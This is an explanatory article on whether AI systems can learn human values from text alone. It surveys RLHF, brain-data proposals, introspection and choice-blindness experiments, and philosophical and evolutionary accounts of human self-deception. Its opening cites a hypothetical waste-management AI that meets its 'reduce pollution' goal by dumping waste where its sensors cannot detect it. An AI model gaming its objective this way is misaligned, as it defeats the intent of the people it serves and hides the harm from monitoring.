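# Self-deception, implicit attitudes and hidden preferences as evidence against learning human values from text alone

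## What is the case against learning values from text alone?

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. It is one approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Writing the goal down in advance tends to fail because people leave most of their conditions unstated. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous waste-management system that has the goal "reduce pollution" and dumps the waste in a neighbouring region where its sensors cannot detect it.

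Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, set out the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principles, under which a machine starts out uncertain about human values and learns about them by observing people's choices. Today's language models learn mostly from a narrower source, written language, which includes books, conversations, instructions and written ratings. Some researchers argue that this text-only value learning cannot succeed, because people hold preferences that they cannot or will not put into words. Several of them propose recordings of brain activity as the missing evidence.

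### How language models take values from text

In pretraining, a language model learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. It picks up human values because people fill their writing with praise, complaint and advice, which it must track to predict well. Nothing at this stage makes the model act on those values. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples of good answers.

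The best-known next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A later method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model judges answers against them, so human judgement enters largely through the wording of the principles.

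RLHF borrows from economics the idea of a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. Raters do make a choice when they mark the better of two answers, but they are choosing between two passages, usually for somebody else's benefit, and won't have to live with the result. In that respect, their marks are closer to stated preferences, which are what people say they want in a survey, prompt or conversation.

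Researchers in the field seldom explain how such marks relate to values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, with two readers scoring each paper against a list of questions. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, while 9% started from principles, and 90% treated values as measurable. Only 29 of the 94 reported how many people did the rating. One exception to this lack of explanation is the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions, which described its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the company's labellers and researchers.

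The 82% is not very surprising, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works about training models on human preferences or feedback, which made a heavy lean towards preferences almost certain. Their readers also agreed only moderately on some questions. They gave the same answer 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but the agreement beyond chance was weak (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). Even so, when ratings define the target, as in the practice they describe, a hidden preference that never shows up in the ratings is lost entirely, and testing against more ratings will not reveal the loss.

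### What people leave out

A person has a hidden preference when they are disposed to favour some outcomes over others but what they say they want does not reflect this. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some preferences are inarticulate, meaning that the person cannot put them into words. For example, a woman might see at once that her new haircut is wrong but be unable to tell the hairdresser how to fix it. She could still recognise a good cut in a photograph, so showing her options may reveal what she wants when asking her does not.

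Suppose an employee tells his manager that he hopes for a promotion, but he actually wants to be passed over because he plans to leave in the spring and would rather not feel guilty about it. This is a concealed preference, one he knows about and chooses not to disclose. He could easily write it down if he trusted the reader. A device that extracted it anyway would be overriding his refusal rather than helping him find words.

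Suppose a man says, and believes, that status means nothing to him, but he has three times taken a lower salary for a grander title. If his friends are right that he cares about status, he has a disowned preference, one he sincerely denies having. Disowned preferences include cases of self-deception, which means forming or keeping a false belief about oneself or the world because one wants it to be true. But his friends are guessing too, and the jobs with grander titles may have offered work he liked better.

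A rival explanation to all of these is that sometimes a person has no settled preference to report. A healthy thirty-year-old asked whether she wants burial or cremation may give one answer on Monday and the other on Friday, depending on how the question came up. Psychologists who think that people construct many preferences while answering would say that she had no wish yet on Monday, so the mismatch is not a sign of a deeper one. A better instrument would not help in such a case and could do harm, because a statistical model fitted to brain activity produces a number whether or not the person has a preference.

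### The argument in four premises

The case for going beyond text, and for brain data in particular, has four premises:

1. What people want departs from what they say they want.
2. Nobody can recover the departure from text.
3. Some other measurement recovers it.
4. What that measurement recovers deserves weight as the person's values.

Someone who thinks that people have unspoken wants, that text cannot supply them and that they matter can conclude that text is not enough, even if no instrument can detect those wants. The case for brain data also requires an instrument that can detect them. If unspoken wants deserve no weight, a system loses nothing of value by missing them.

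Psychologists supply most of the evidence that what people say differs from what they want. They compare people's explanations of their choices with causes that the experimenter controlled. They look for motivated reasoning, in which people search for or weigh evidence in ways that favour a conclusion they want. They also compare self-reports with implicit measures, tests used to infer an attitude from speed or errors instead of asking about it. The most famous is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task used to infer how strongly a person associates two categories with good and bad, or with other attributes.

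Finding a gap between what people say about themselves and what they value does not establish the much stronger claim that text cannot close it. What a person says about themselves is a small part of the written record. People also confess anonymously, novelists describe characters who fool themselves, and relatives write down what they have noticed. Some researchers think language models already have a good grasp of human values from such material. The relevant evidence would come from testing whether a model can use text to predict something that people held back. The result may well depend on whether the model is predicting the preferences of people in general or of one person. A large corpus can teach a model that many employees hide their plans to leave, but it may not show whether a particular employee does.

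Whether choices, implicit measures or neural decoders do better than text is also an empirical question. Neural decoders are statistical models that predict a choice, rating or state from recorded brain activity. To do better, a measurement has to predict something about the person that their words did not.

No experiment can settle whether a recovered preference counts as one of the person's values. A scanner might well pick up cravings in a smoker who is trying to quit, but she would be right to object if a shopping assistant ordered cigarettes because of them. The evidence on this question consists of philosophical argument and what people say when shown the finding. On a related question, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, favours inferring human loss functions, roughly the quantities that learning in the brain works to reduce, without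 copying them into machines, partly because the right values for an AI may differ from a human's.

### Brain data as the proposed remedy

People proposed looking for values in the brain before today's language models existed. A commenter on the forum post *neurotechnology is critical for ai alignment* recalls arguing for this around 2010, in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The commenter used to call it "basically an exercise in applied neuroscience".

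In their 2017 paper, Sarma and colleagues propose using neuropsychology to supply the initial guess about human values that an AI needs before it can infer them from behaviour. With a better initial guess, the system needs fewer examples, and since it acts while it learns, it should do less damage. They do not ask for recordings of particular people. Their 2018 paper suggests dividing human values into three groups: reward systems common to all mammals (play, grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care), human elaborations of these such as gift giving and group affiliation, and the products of deliberation, which people probably inherit through culture. Text looks like a good source for at least the products of deliberation, since people pass on so much of their culture in writing.

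Both papers warn that the research they draw on may not replicate. Replication projects had found very low rates of reproducibility in several areas of science, and in 2018 Sarma and colleagues called this "a key obstacle" to their own programme. If the findings behind an account of human values do not replicate, an AI that starts from that account starts from a mistake. Sarma and colleagues proposed to identify "linchpin" results, the ones most other results depend on, and check those first. They also opened a public project to collect candidates.

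They mention a dispute over the list of mammalian reward systems, which comes from affective neuroscience, a field whose founders hold that evolution built the basic emotions into the brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and that the older literature may rest on questionable readings of limited studies. If Barrett is right, the bottom layer of the scheme is doubtful. The same caution applies to the case against learning values from text, because the evidence that people misreport what they want comes from the same psychology.

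In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long moved from general knowledge of the brain to recordings of individuals. A brain-computer interface records neural activity and passes it to a computer. Long hopes that such recordings would narrow down the value functions that fit a person further than language and behaviour alone can, and that this might help even if no one can "read" values in the brain. A related suggestion is to replace a rater's yes or no with a richer signal of approval.

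Long is very tentative about these proposals, calling them "very sketchy" and crediting most of the ideas to conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The use people raise most often is value learning, but Long writes that "it's hard to say more about what this proposal would look like" without detailed ideas about how brains represent value. Someone would first have to tie the signals to actual sentiments. Long also leaves open whether a brain signal would beat asking people for a rating from 1 to 10, and points out that researchers have barely tried cheaper sources such as facial expression, pupil size and heart rate. A reply to the post suggests it might, because a reaction may mix amusement, disgust and excitement, and hardly anyone can introspect on fifteen such scales at once. That would help with inarticulate preferences, but not with the man who denies caring about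 status.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records a two-hour meeting in which 16 researchers and specialists sorted their ideas into six groups, two of which bear directly on value learning. Supporters of the first argue that text and images are "only artifacts of human cognition" and hold a tiny fraction of people's intentions and values, so they would train models on a large body of brain recordings, with or without labels for the values involved. The second group of ideas would turn brain signals into a reward, for instance by measuring well-being across humanity with cheap devices, or by letting an AI test people's responses to actions it is considering. When the participants ranked all six groups, they rated the ideas with the most promise for alignment as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. These were quick judgements made in break-out rooms,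 and the write-up is presented as preliminary.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, gives the fullest recent statement of the case. All voluntary action originates in the brain, so Donoso treats a person's observable actions, including everything they write, as a projection of their brain activity. Donoso hypothesizes that the part of this activity a scanner captures contains information that the actions lack. On this view, ratings capture only part of how people value things, and "reinforcement learning from human brain" would supplement the usual text with signals from the brain's valuation regions at chosen steps in training.

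A brain almost certainly holds more information than its owner writes down. But the notation does not establish whether the extra information a scanner captures is related to values, or whether a model could have inferred it from text by millions of other people. Donoso grants that the recordings are noisy, that they differ from person to person, and that activity in a brain region is not enough to identify a mental process. Donoso also says there has been limited research on using the higher-level valuation signals to train AI.

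The summary that opens *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces published in October, has no such hedges. Pugnet expects external constraints on AI to work for a few years, after which only "alignment-by-integration", the coupling of human values and intents to the machine, will last. Pugnet says brain data would let AI learn those values "directly rather than inferring them from our cognitive artifacts". "Directly" is too strong, because a neural decoder would still have to infer the values from brain recordings.

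### How to tell whether a measurement adds anything

The claim that brain signals or implicit measures provide information that words leave out is a claim about prediction, and researchers use the same few statistical terms when they test it.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the differences between people on one score that goes along with differences on the other. A test that correlates with charitable giving at r = 0.10 therefore explains 1% of the variance in giving (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on the test has about a 53% chance of being in the upper half of givers, compared with 50% by chance. A difference of that size can matter across a whole population, but it is almost no help to an assistant trying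 to work out what one user wants.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on the same test at two times. Unreliable measures cannot be expected to correlate strongly with anything, because random error weakens the correlation. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.63 for reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80. The underlying relation may therefore be stronger than a weak correlation suggests, and statisticians can estimate how much stronger. That estimate is useful to a theorist but does not help a person when an AI has to act on their single noisy score.

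Incremental validity is how much a measure improves the prediction of behaviour when added to another measure, usually self-report. It can be zero even for a test that looks quite good alone. Suppose self-report correlates with some behaviour at 0.50, a new test correlates with it at 0.30, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.60. The test alone explains 9% of the variance in the behaviour, but it adds nothing to self-report, which explains 25% with or without it. To show that text falls short, a brain signal would have to improve on a prediction made from everything the person has written and from what others have written about people like them, which is harder than improving on a questionnaire.

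## How well can people report what they want and why they chose it?

The first premise of the case against learning human values from text alone is that what people want differs from what they say they want. This is easy to believe of people with something to hide. The premise would be stronger if people also misreported their wants and reasons when nothing was at stake, such as when explaining why they picked one pair of stockings over another. Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the 1970s. Many concluded that people have little insight into their own minds, but some of the more careful recent experiments suggest that people have a good deal of insight.

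### Knowing what you like and knowing why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people think of a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, so they are right only when the true cause is obvious.

In one experiment, researchers pretending to run a consumer survey in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later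 had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these choices were not typical. However, their own guesses about what would sway people were no better than the participants'. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

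A correct explanation does not prove that someone looked inward to find it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that people show self-knowledge only when their explanations are more accurate than those of outsiders who have only heard the situation described. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, students judged a job applicant whose details the experimenters had varied, then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgement. Their estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence, but only between −0.31 and 0.14 for judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. Outsiders' estimates were about as accurate as the students' for every judgement.

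These findings concern the causes of a choice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know far more than any observer about their own sensations, and probably about their "emotions, evaluations, and plans". The difference matters for value learning. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose the right-hand stockings does not have a hidden preference for things on the right, and an AI that inferred one from her purchases would serve her worse than one that believed what she said.

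Some of the older experiments they reviewed do concern evaluations themselves. In one, people with a fear of snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat staying steady while they looked at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but did not describe themselves as less afraid. Their fear may have fallen without their noticing, or the question may have been too coarse to detect a small drop. In another, students wrote essays against their own opinions, moved towards the position in the essay, and then misremembered the new opinion as the one they had held a week earlier. The first questionnaire still showed the old opinion, so in this case the written record was more accurate than introspection.

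### When experimenters swap the choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once and at most 26% in all, and did no better when the two faces looked very different. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as real ones. Some praised a feature that only the face they were handed had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman.

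The researchers named the effect choice blindness and then looked for it in opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a nine-point scale. A slip of paper then came off the form and reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to have wanted to permit it. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had just said. People were somewhat less likely to miss a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at either end of the scale.

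Other experiments have reproduced the effect, with detection rates that depend heavily on the design. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the changes to their political answers in one experiment and 41% in another. Participants noticed 40.5% of 264 changes in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, and 40% of 131 in the first experiment of *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, carried out in Argentina. None of the participants in the Argentine experiment who had named a presidential candidate at the start changed their vote by the end. People may well miss a change to a single answer on a form and still know whom they support.

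All of these rates are accurate only if people who notice a swap say so. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of the swaps at the time but claimed afterwards to have noticed more than half. Some may have made the later claim to save face. But Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable, which suggests that deference keeps some of them quiet.

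*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) is the most direct challenge to the effect. Researchers in Tübingen ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. The participants picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Ten people had reported no swaps during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had still made up reasons for choosing those pictures.

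The second experiment used faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor identified afterwards, so they may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to a change they weren't aware of. The memory test also came after the explanation, when participants could have worked out some of the answers from their own tastes. People also find it harder to question sleight of hand than a computer error, so the original result may be partly right. But failing to report a swap can no longer count as proof that someone has lost track of what they chose.

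### How well people know their own weights

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks reviewed the wider evidence for unconscious influences and found little of it convincing. They checked whether each experimenter had questioned people soon after the choice, given them good memory cues, avoided pressuring them to answer a certain way, and asked about the information that drove the choice.

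Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails the last of these tests. Most people inspect a row of goods from left to right. A shopper who follows the rule "if this one is no worse than the last, prefer it" will therefore choose the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings. Quality is then her honest reason, and position affects her choice only by setting the order of inspection. They compare the original claim to saying that someone who saw several flats earlier in the week, then took one she saw on Thursday, was unconsciously influenced by the day.

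Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule, and they did not mention one. A philosopher's commentary published with Newell and Shanks suggests why. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any pair, and any reason a shopper gave for thinking hers the best had to be wrong. Such cases test introspection under unusually poor conditions, so they are a weak guide to how well it normally works.

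Choices that people make for real reasons are a fairer test. Researchers can ask a person to judge many cases that vary on several features, use regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, and compare these weights with the ones the person reports. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.34. People do better when they can recognise their weights than when they must state them. In another study, doctors decided on prescriptions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor was shown 12 bar charts of weights, including their own, and asked to pick the three closest to how they decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This looks like a mild case of people having preferences they can't fully put into words.

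Two studies by Reilly and Doherty favour learning from choices. In almost every case, the weights inferred from a person's past judgements predicted their new ones better than the weights the person said they gave each factor. Newell and Shanks think part of this advantage is an artefact, because people state their weights once, while the regression used to infer them averages over many judgements.

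Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran the most thorough test of this kind, with 1,144 participants across five studies. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features such as size or kitchen quality. They then rated how much they had cared about each feature and said which shortcuts they had used, such as deciding on one feature alone. Earlier research had assumed that everyone weighs every feature and adds up the results, but only 40% of these participants did. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices, so that people who used shortcuts would not seem to lack self-knowledge just because the wrong model had been applied to them.

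For homes, the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, the average was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% by chance. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, the mean guess was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

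They also ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned money for judging that person's weights correctly. The participants' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' judgments did for homes, and five times as much for films. People evidently knew something about their priorities that another person could not work out from 100 of their choices. The study cannot show that they know more than a statistical model would, because their reports were scored against a model fitted to those same choices.

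The conditions favoured introspection, because the features were listed in a table, the stakes were low, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Rating nine listed features is also much easier than thinking of them unprompted when writing an instruction to an AI, and researchers have separately compared written prompts with choices. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people generally don't know their own priorities. They fit better with the idea that people know how they weigh the information they are shown but miss the effects of order, earlier cues and other things they would never think of as reasons.

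### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons can also change what they prefer. In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home from a set of reproductions of paintings and humorous pictures. Half of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. About a third of this group took a humorous poster, while almost nobody in the other group did. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

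Wilson and colleagues' explanation was that it is easier to say what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is pleasing about a Monet, so the students who wrote reasons talked themselves into liking the funny picture, and the liking wore off. The study was small and concerned posters, but it is among the better evidence for preferences that people struggle to put into words, because later satisfaction is a check that doesn't depend on the reasons or the choice. It counts against relying on written justifications, but not against asking people which poster they like, since the students who simply chose did well.

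### Hidden, or not yet formed?

A preference that changes when someone asks about it may not have been there beforehand. The standard demonstration uses two bets:

- **The safer bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

A safer bet and a long shot can pay almost the same on average, such as $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, ask more for the long shot. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but asks $3.50 for it and $5 for the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that 127 of 173 people put the higher price on the long shot in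 every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

The usual explanation is that naming a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money, so they start from $16 and come down too little. Choosing draws their attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. But the woman might instead have a settled preference for the safer bet and be bad at pricing.

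A third way of asking helps separate these explanations. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. They traced most reversals to people who priced the long shot above the cash but chose the cash over it. These people's prices conflicted with both kinds of choice, which suggests that some of them had a steady preference and misreported it when they named a price. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both kinds of choice may have drawn attention to the same features of the bets.

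Choice blindness can be read in the same two ways. Someone who opposes surveillance and argues for it a few minutes later may have had a leaning towards it that her first answer left out, or may never have had a firm view. Hall and colleagues point out that dismissing every reversible opinion as unreal would leave half the Swedish population with no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. That conclusion is less strange if opinions can be partly formed, firm enough to rule out some positions but not to answer every survey question.

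To tell a hidden preference from an unformed one, researchers would need to measure people before anyone asked them the question. They could recruit a few hundred people who, like the thirty-year-old in the earlier example, have never thought about burial or cremation. They could first record these people's brain activity or read their diaries, and then ask what they want, randomly varying the wording and the order of the options. If these people have hidden preferences, the early measurement should predict their answers under every wording, and should predict their choices months later better than those answers do. If they have none, the wording should sway their answers and the early measurement should add no predictive power, though that could also happen if the instrument were poor.

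Preferences have to be measured before the experiment because answering can itself create a preference. Choice-blindness researchers have reported that people's preferences shift after they accept a swapped option, so even an answer that stays the same afterward may reflect a preference formed during the experiment. The studies of stockings, faces and bets did not measure preferences beforehand, so they cannot show that their participants had a preference to hide.

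## Do people deceive themselves about what they want?

The shoppers who picked the right-hand stockings had nothing to gain from misunderstanding their choice, but a man who sincerely denies caring about status gets to think well of himself. If many people deceive themselves in this way, their writing will err in the same flattering direction, and collecting more of it will not cancel out the error. Whether a better way of measuring what people want could correct it depends partly on whether the man still knows the truth somewhere in his mind, as some philosophical accounts of self-deception hold, or never learned it, as others do.

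### How can one person be both deceiver and deceived?

In an ordinary deception, the deceiver knows the truth and intends someone else to believe a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise when philosophers apply this model to a single person. The static paradox is about the resulting state of mind. If a woman deceives herself into thinking her husband is faithful, then as deceiver she believes that he is having an affair and as victim she believes that he isn't, and it seems impossible to believe both in full awareness. The dynamic paradox is about how she could deceive herself in the first place, since a trick should not work on someone who knows she is playing it.

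Some philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind. Some of them posit a part of the person that has its own beliefs and aims and deceives the rest. Donald Davidson posited only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. In a standard example, an official recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil, and this recognition drives him to believe that he is not involved. He still holds the unwelcome belief but has no conscious access to it.

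Critics object that this solves one puzzle by inventing a strange kind of mind. Some philosophers who also think self-deception is intentional describe it as a process that takes time. An official might destroy the records of her crimes and write a false diary, expecting to forget that she did so. If she believes the diary a year later, she has deceived herself on purpose but no longer holds the true belief in any part of her mind.

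Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that the comparison with ordinary deception is the mistake. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception:

1. The belief that the person acquires is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a way that is biased by a motive.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route.
4. The evidence the person has at the time favours the opposite belief.

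People can deceive themselves without intending to and without knowing the truth. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is fond of Roz, who refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Because Sid wants her to love him, he concludes that she is playing hard to get.

One objection is that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele replies that whether they do depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for them. Someone who loves a brand of chocolate may need a lot of evidence before he believes that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would lose credibility by being wrong, so he would take the same evidence more seriously.

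Another objection concerns people who seem to know what they deny. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she avoids looking at her test results and feels dread when her teacher emails. Mele would say that she need only suspect she is failing. His critics think suspicion is too weak to explain the most conflicted cases. Some of his defenders answer that a person who knows the truth and avoids thinking about it is not deceived. Mele's account explains ordinary cases like Sid's much more simply, but it is harder to say whether it covers every case like Ellen's.

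The two accounts differ on what a measuring instrument could detect. Suppose the man who denies caring about status does care. On Davidson's account, he also believes that he cares, and a good enough instrument might detect that belief. On Mele's account, he has no such belief, because he has explained away each grand job title and never drawn the conclusion that his friends drew. His concern for status may still show in his choices, his envy or his brain activity, but someone would have to infer it from those signs, as his friends did, and could be wrong for the same reasons. A few philosophers hold that there is sometimes no definite fact about what a self-deceived person believes, in which case even a perfect instrument could not settle the question.

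In most of the philosophers' examples, however, the person's preference is obvious. Sid would happily say that he wants Roz to love him, and his mistake is about whether she does. An AI that believed him about his wishes but doubted him about Roz would understand him quite well. It could not safely infer his wishes from his false beliefs, because people also deceive themselves into believing things they don't want to be true. A jealous husband may become convinced on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, even though he badly wants her to be faithful.

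### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive one another. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that someone who believes their own falsehood avoids showing the signs that give away a conscious liar. They also suggest that self-deception takes less mental effort than lying and may bring a milder punishment if the falsehood is discovered. On this theory, a politician who wants power will win more votes if he believes he only wants to serve. People's accounts of their own motives should therefore be least accurate when a flattering account would benefit them.

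In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson extend this idea to everyday institutions. They argue that people hide selfish motives from themselves, especially the desire for status and allies, and that schools, hospitals and charities largely serve those motives. Students say they go to university to learn, but much of the value of a degree comes from showing employers they are clever and diligent. Families buy medical care partly to show they care about each other, which would help explain why people pay for treatment that does little for their health. Donors want to look generous, so they seldom check how much good a charity does.

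If Simler and Hanson are right, disowned preferences are very common. But an institution can have an effect that nobody in it is seeking. Employers might favour graduates because diligent people tend to finish degrees, even if every student had enrolled out of love for the subject. Many students also say openly that they are there to get a job, so that motive is hardly hidden. The explanation is also very flexible, since almost any act of kindness can be redescribed as a bid for status. Simler and Hanson drew their evidence largely from published research, so a language model could learn about these motives from text.

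Critics of the evolutionary theory argue that false beliefs are harmful. A man who overrates his strength, for example, may start fights he loses. Self-deception might instead be a by-product of other mental abilities. In laboratory studies, people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which suggests that a liar has little need to fool himself first. Supporters of the theory reply that spouses and employers may detect lies better than strangers in a laboratory do.

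Two economists tested the theory in Munich experiments published in 2019. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before any of these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and was paid in a way that made honest answers the most profitable. The average estimate was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the rest, when the true average had to be 50%. The difference was only just statistically significant, and is no longer significant without one very unconfident person. However, a follow-up with 400 people found a similar difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

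The economists then gave the persuaders a noisy hint about their results, so that chance made some more confident and others less. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the listeners' estimates of a persuader's chances by about 0.32 points, even though the persuaders could say only one scripted sentence. The economists also tried training some listeners to spot lies, but a fault in the randomisation made those results hard to interpret. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that confidence persuades than to the claim that self-deception evolved to evade lie detection.

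Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found similar results. Their participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. They also looked for feedback in ways that tended to bring good news, and became more persuasive as their confidence grew. Outside the laboratory, von Hippel and collaborators followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Scientific American reported that boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular but no better at sport.

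This is fairly good evidence that having an audience inflates people's opinions of themselves. The Munich effect was only four to six percentage points, though, and people with higher test scores still gave higher estimates. The participants also all knew what they wanted, which was to be paid for appearing intelligent.

### Do self-deceivers also believe the truth?

Two older experiments tested whether people can hold a true belief and a false one at once. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, defined a self-deceived person as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time and has a motive for being unaware of one of them. They played recordings of voices to 60 undergraduates and asked which were their own. Even when the students answered wrongly, bodily signs such as changes in skin conductance suggested that they had recognised the voice at some level. In a second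 experiment, with another 60 students, the researchers first made each student succeed or fail at a task. Students who had failed were more likely to miss their own voice, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

Gur and Sackeim concluded that some of these mistakes were self-deception. Mele replies that a person's skin may react to a familiar voice before the person has formed any belief about whose it is. He also points out that Douglas and Gibbins found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, about whom the students had less reason to deceive themselves. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), a reply to Sackeim and Gur, argues that the data can be explained without self-deception. Anyone who hopes to read beliefs or wishes from the brain faces the same problem, because a signal that usually accompanies a belief can also occur without it.

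Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, then exercise and repeat the test. Between the two trials, the researchers told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others the opposite. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a long life, although holding an arm in cold water for longer does not improve the heart.

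Most of the students denied trying to change their result. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of them believed at some level that they had tried, while also believing that they had not. Mele accepts that the students may have deceived themselves about what they were doing, but sees no need to assume the hidden belief. A student who wanted a healthy heart and thought a longer time would be a sign of one had enough reason to hold on, without noticing that this was the reason.

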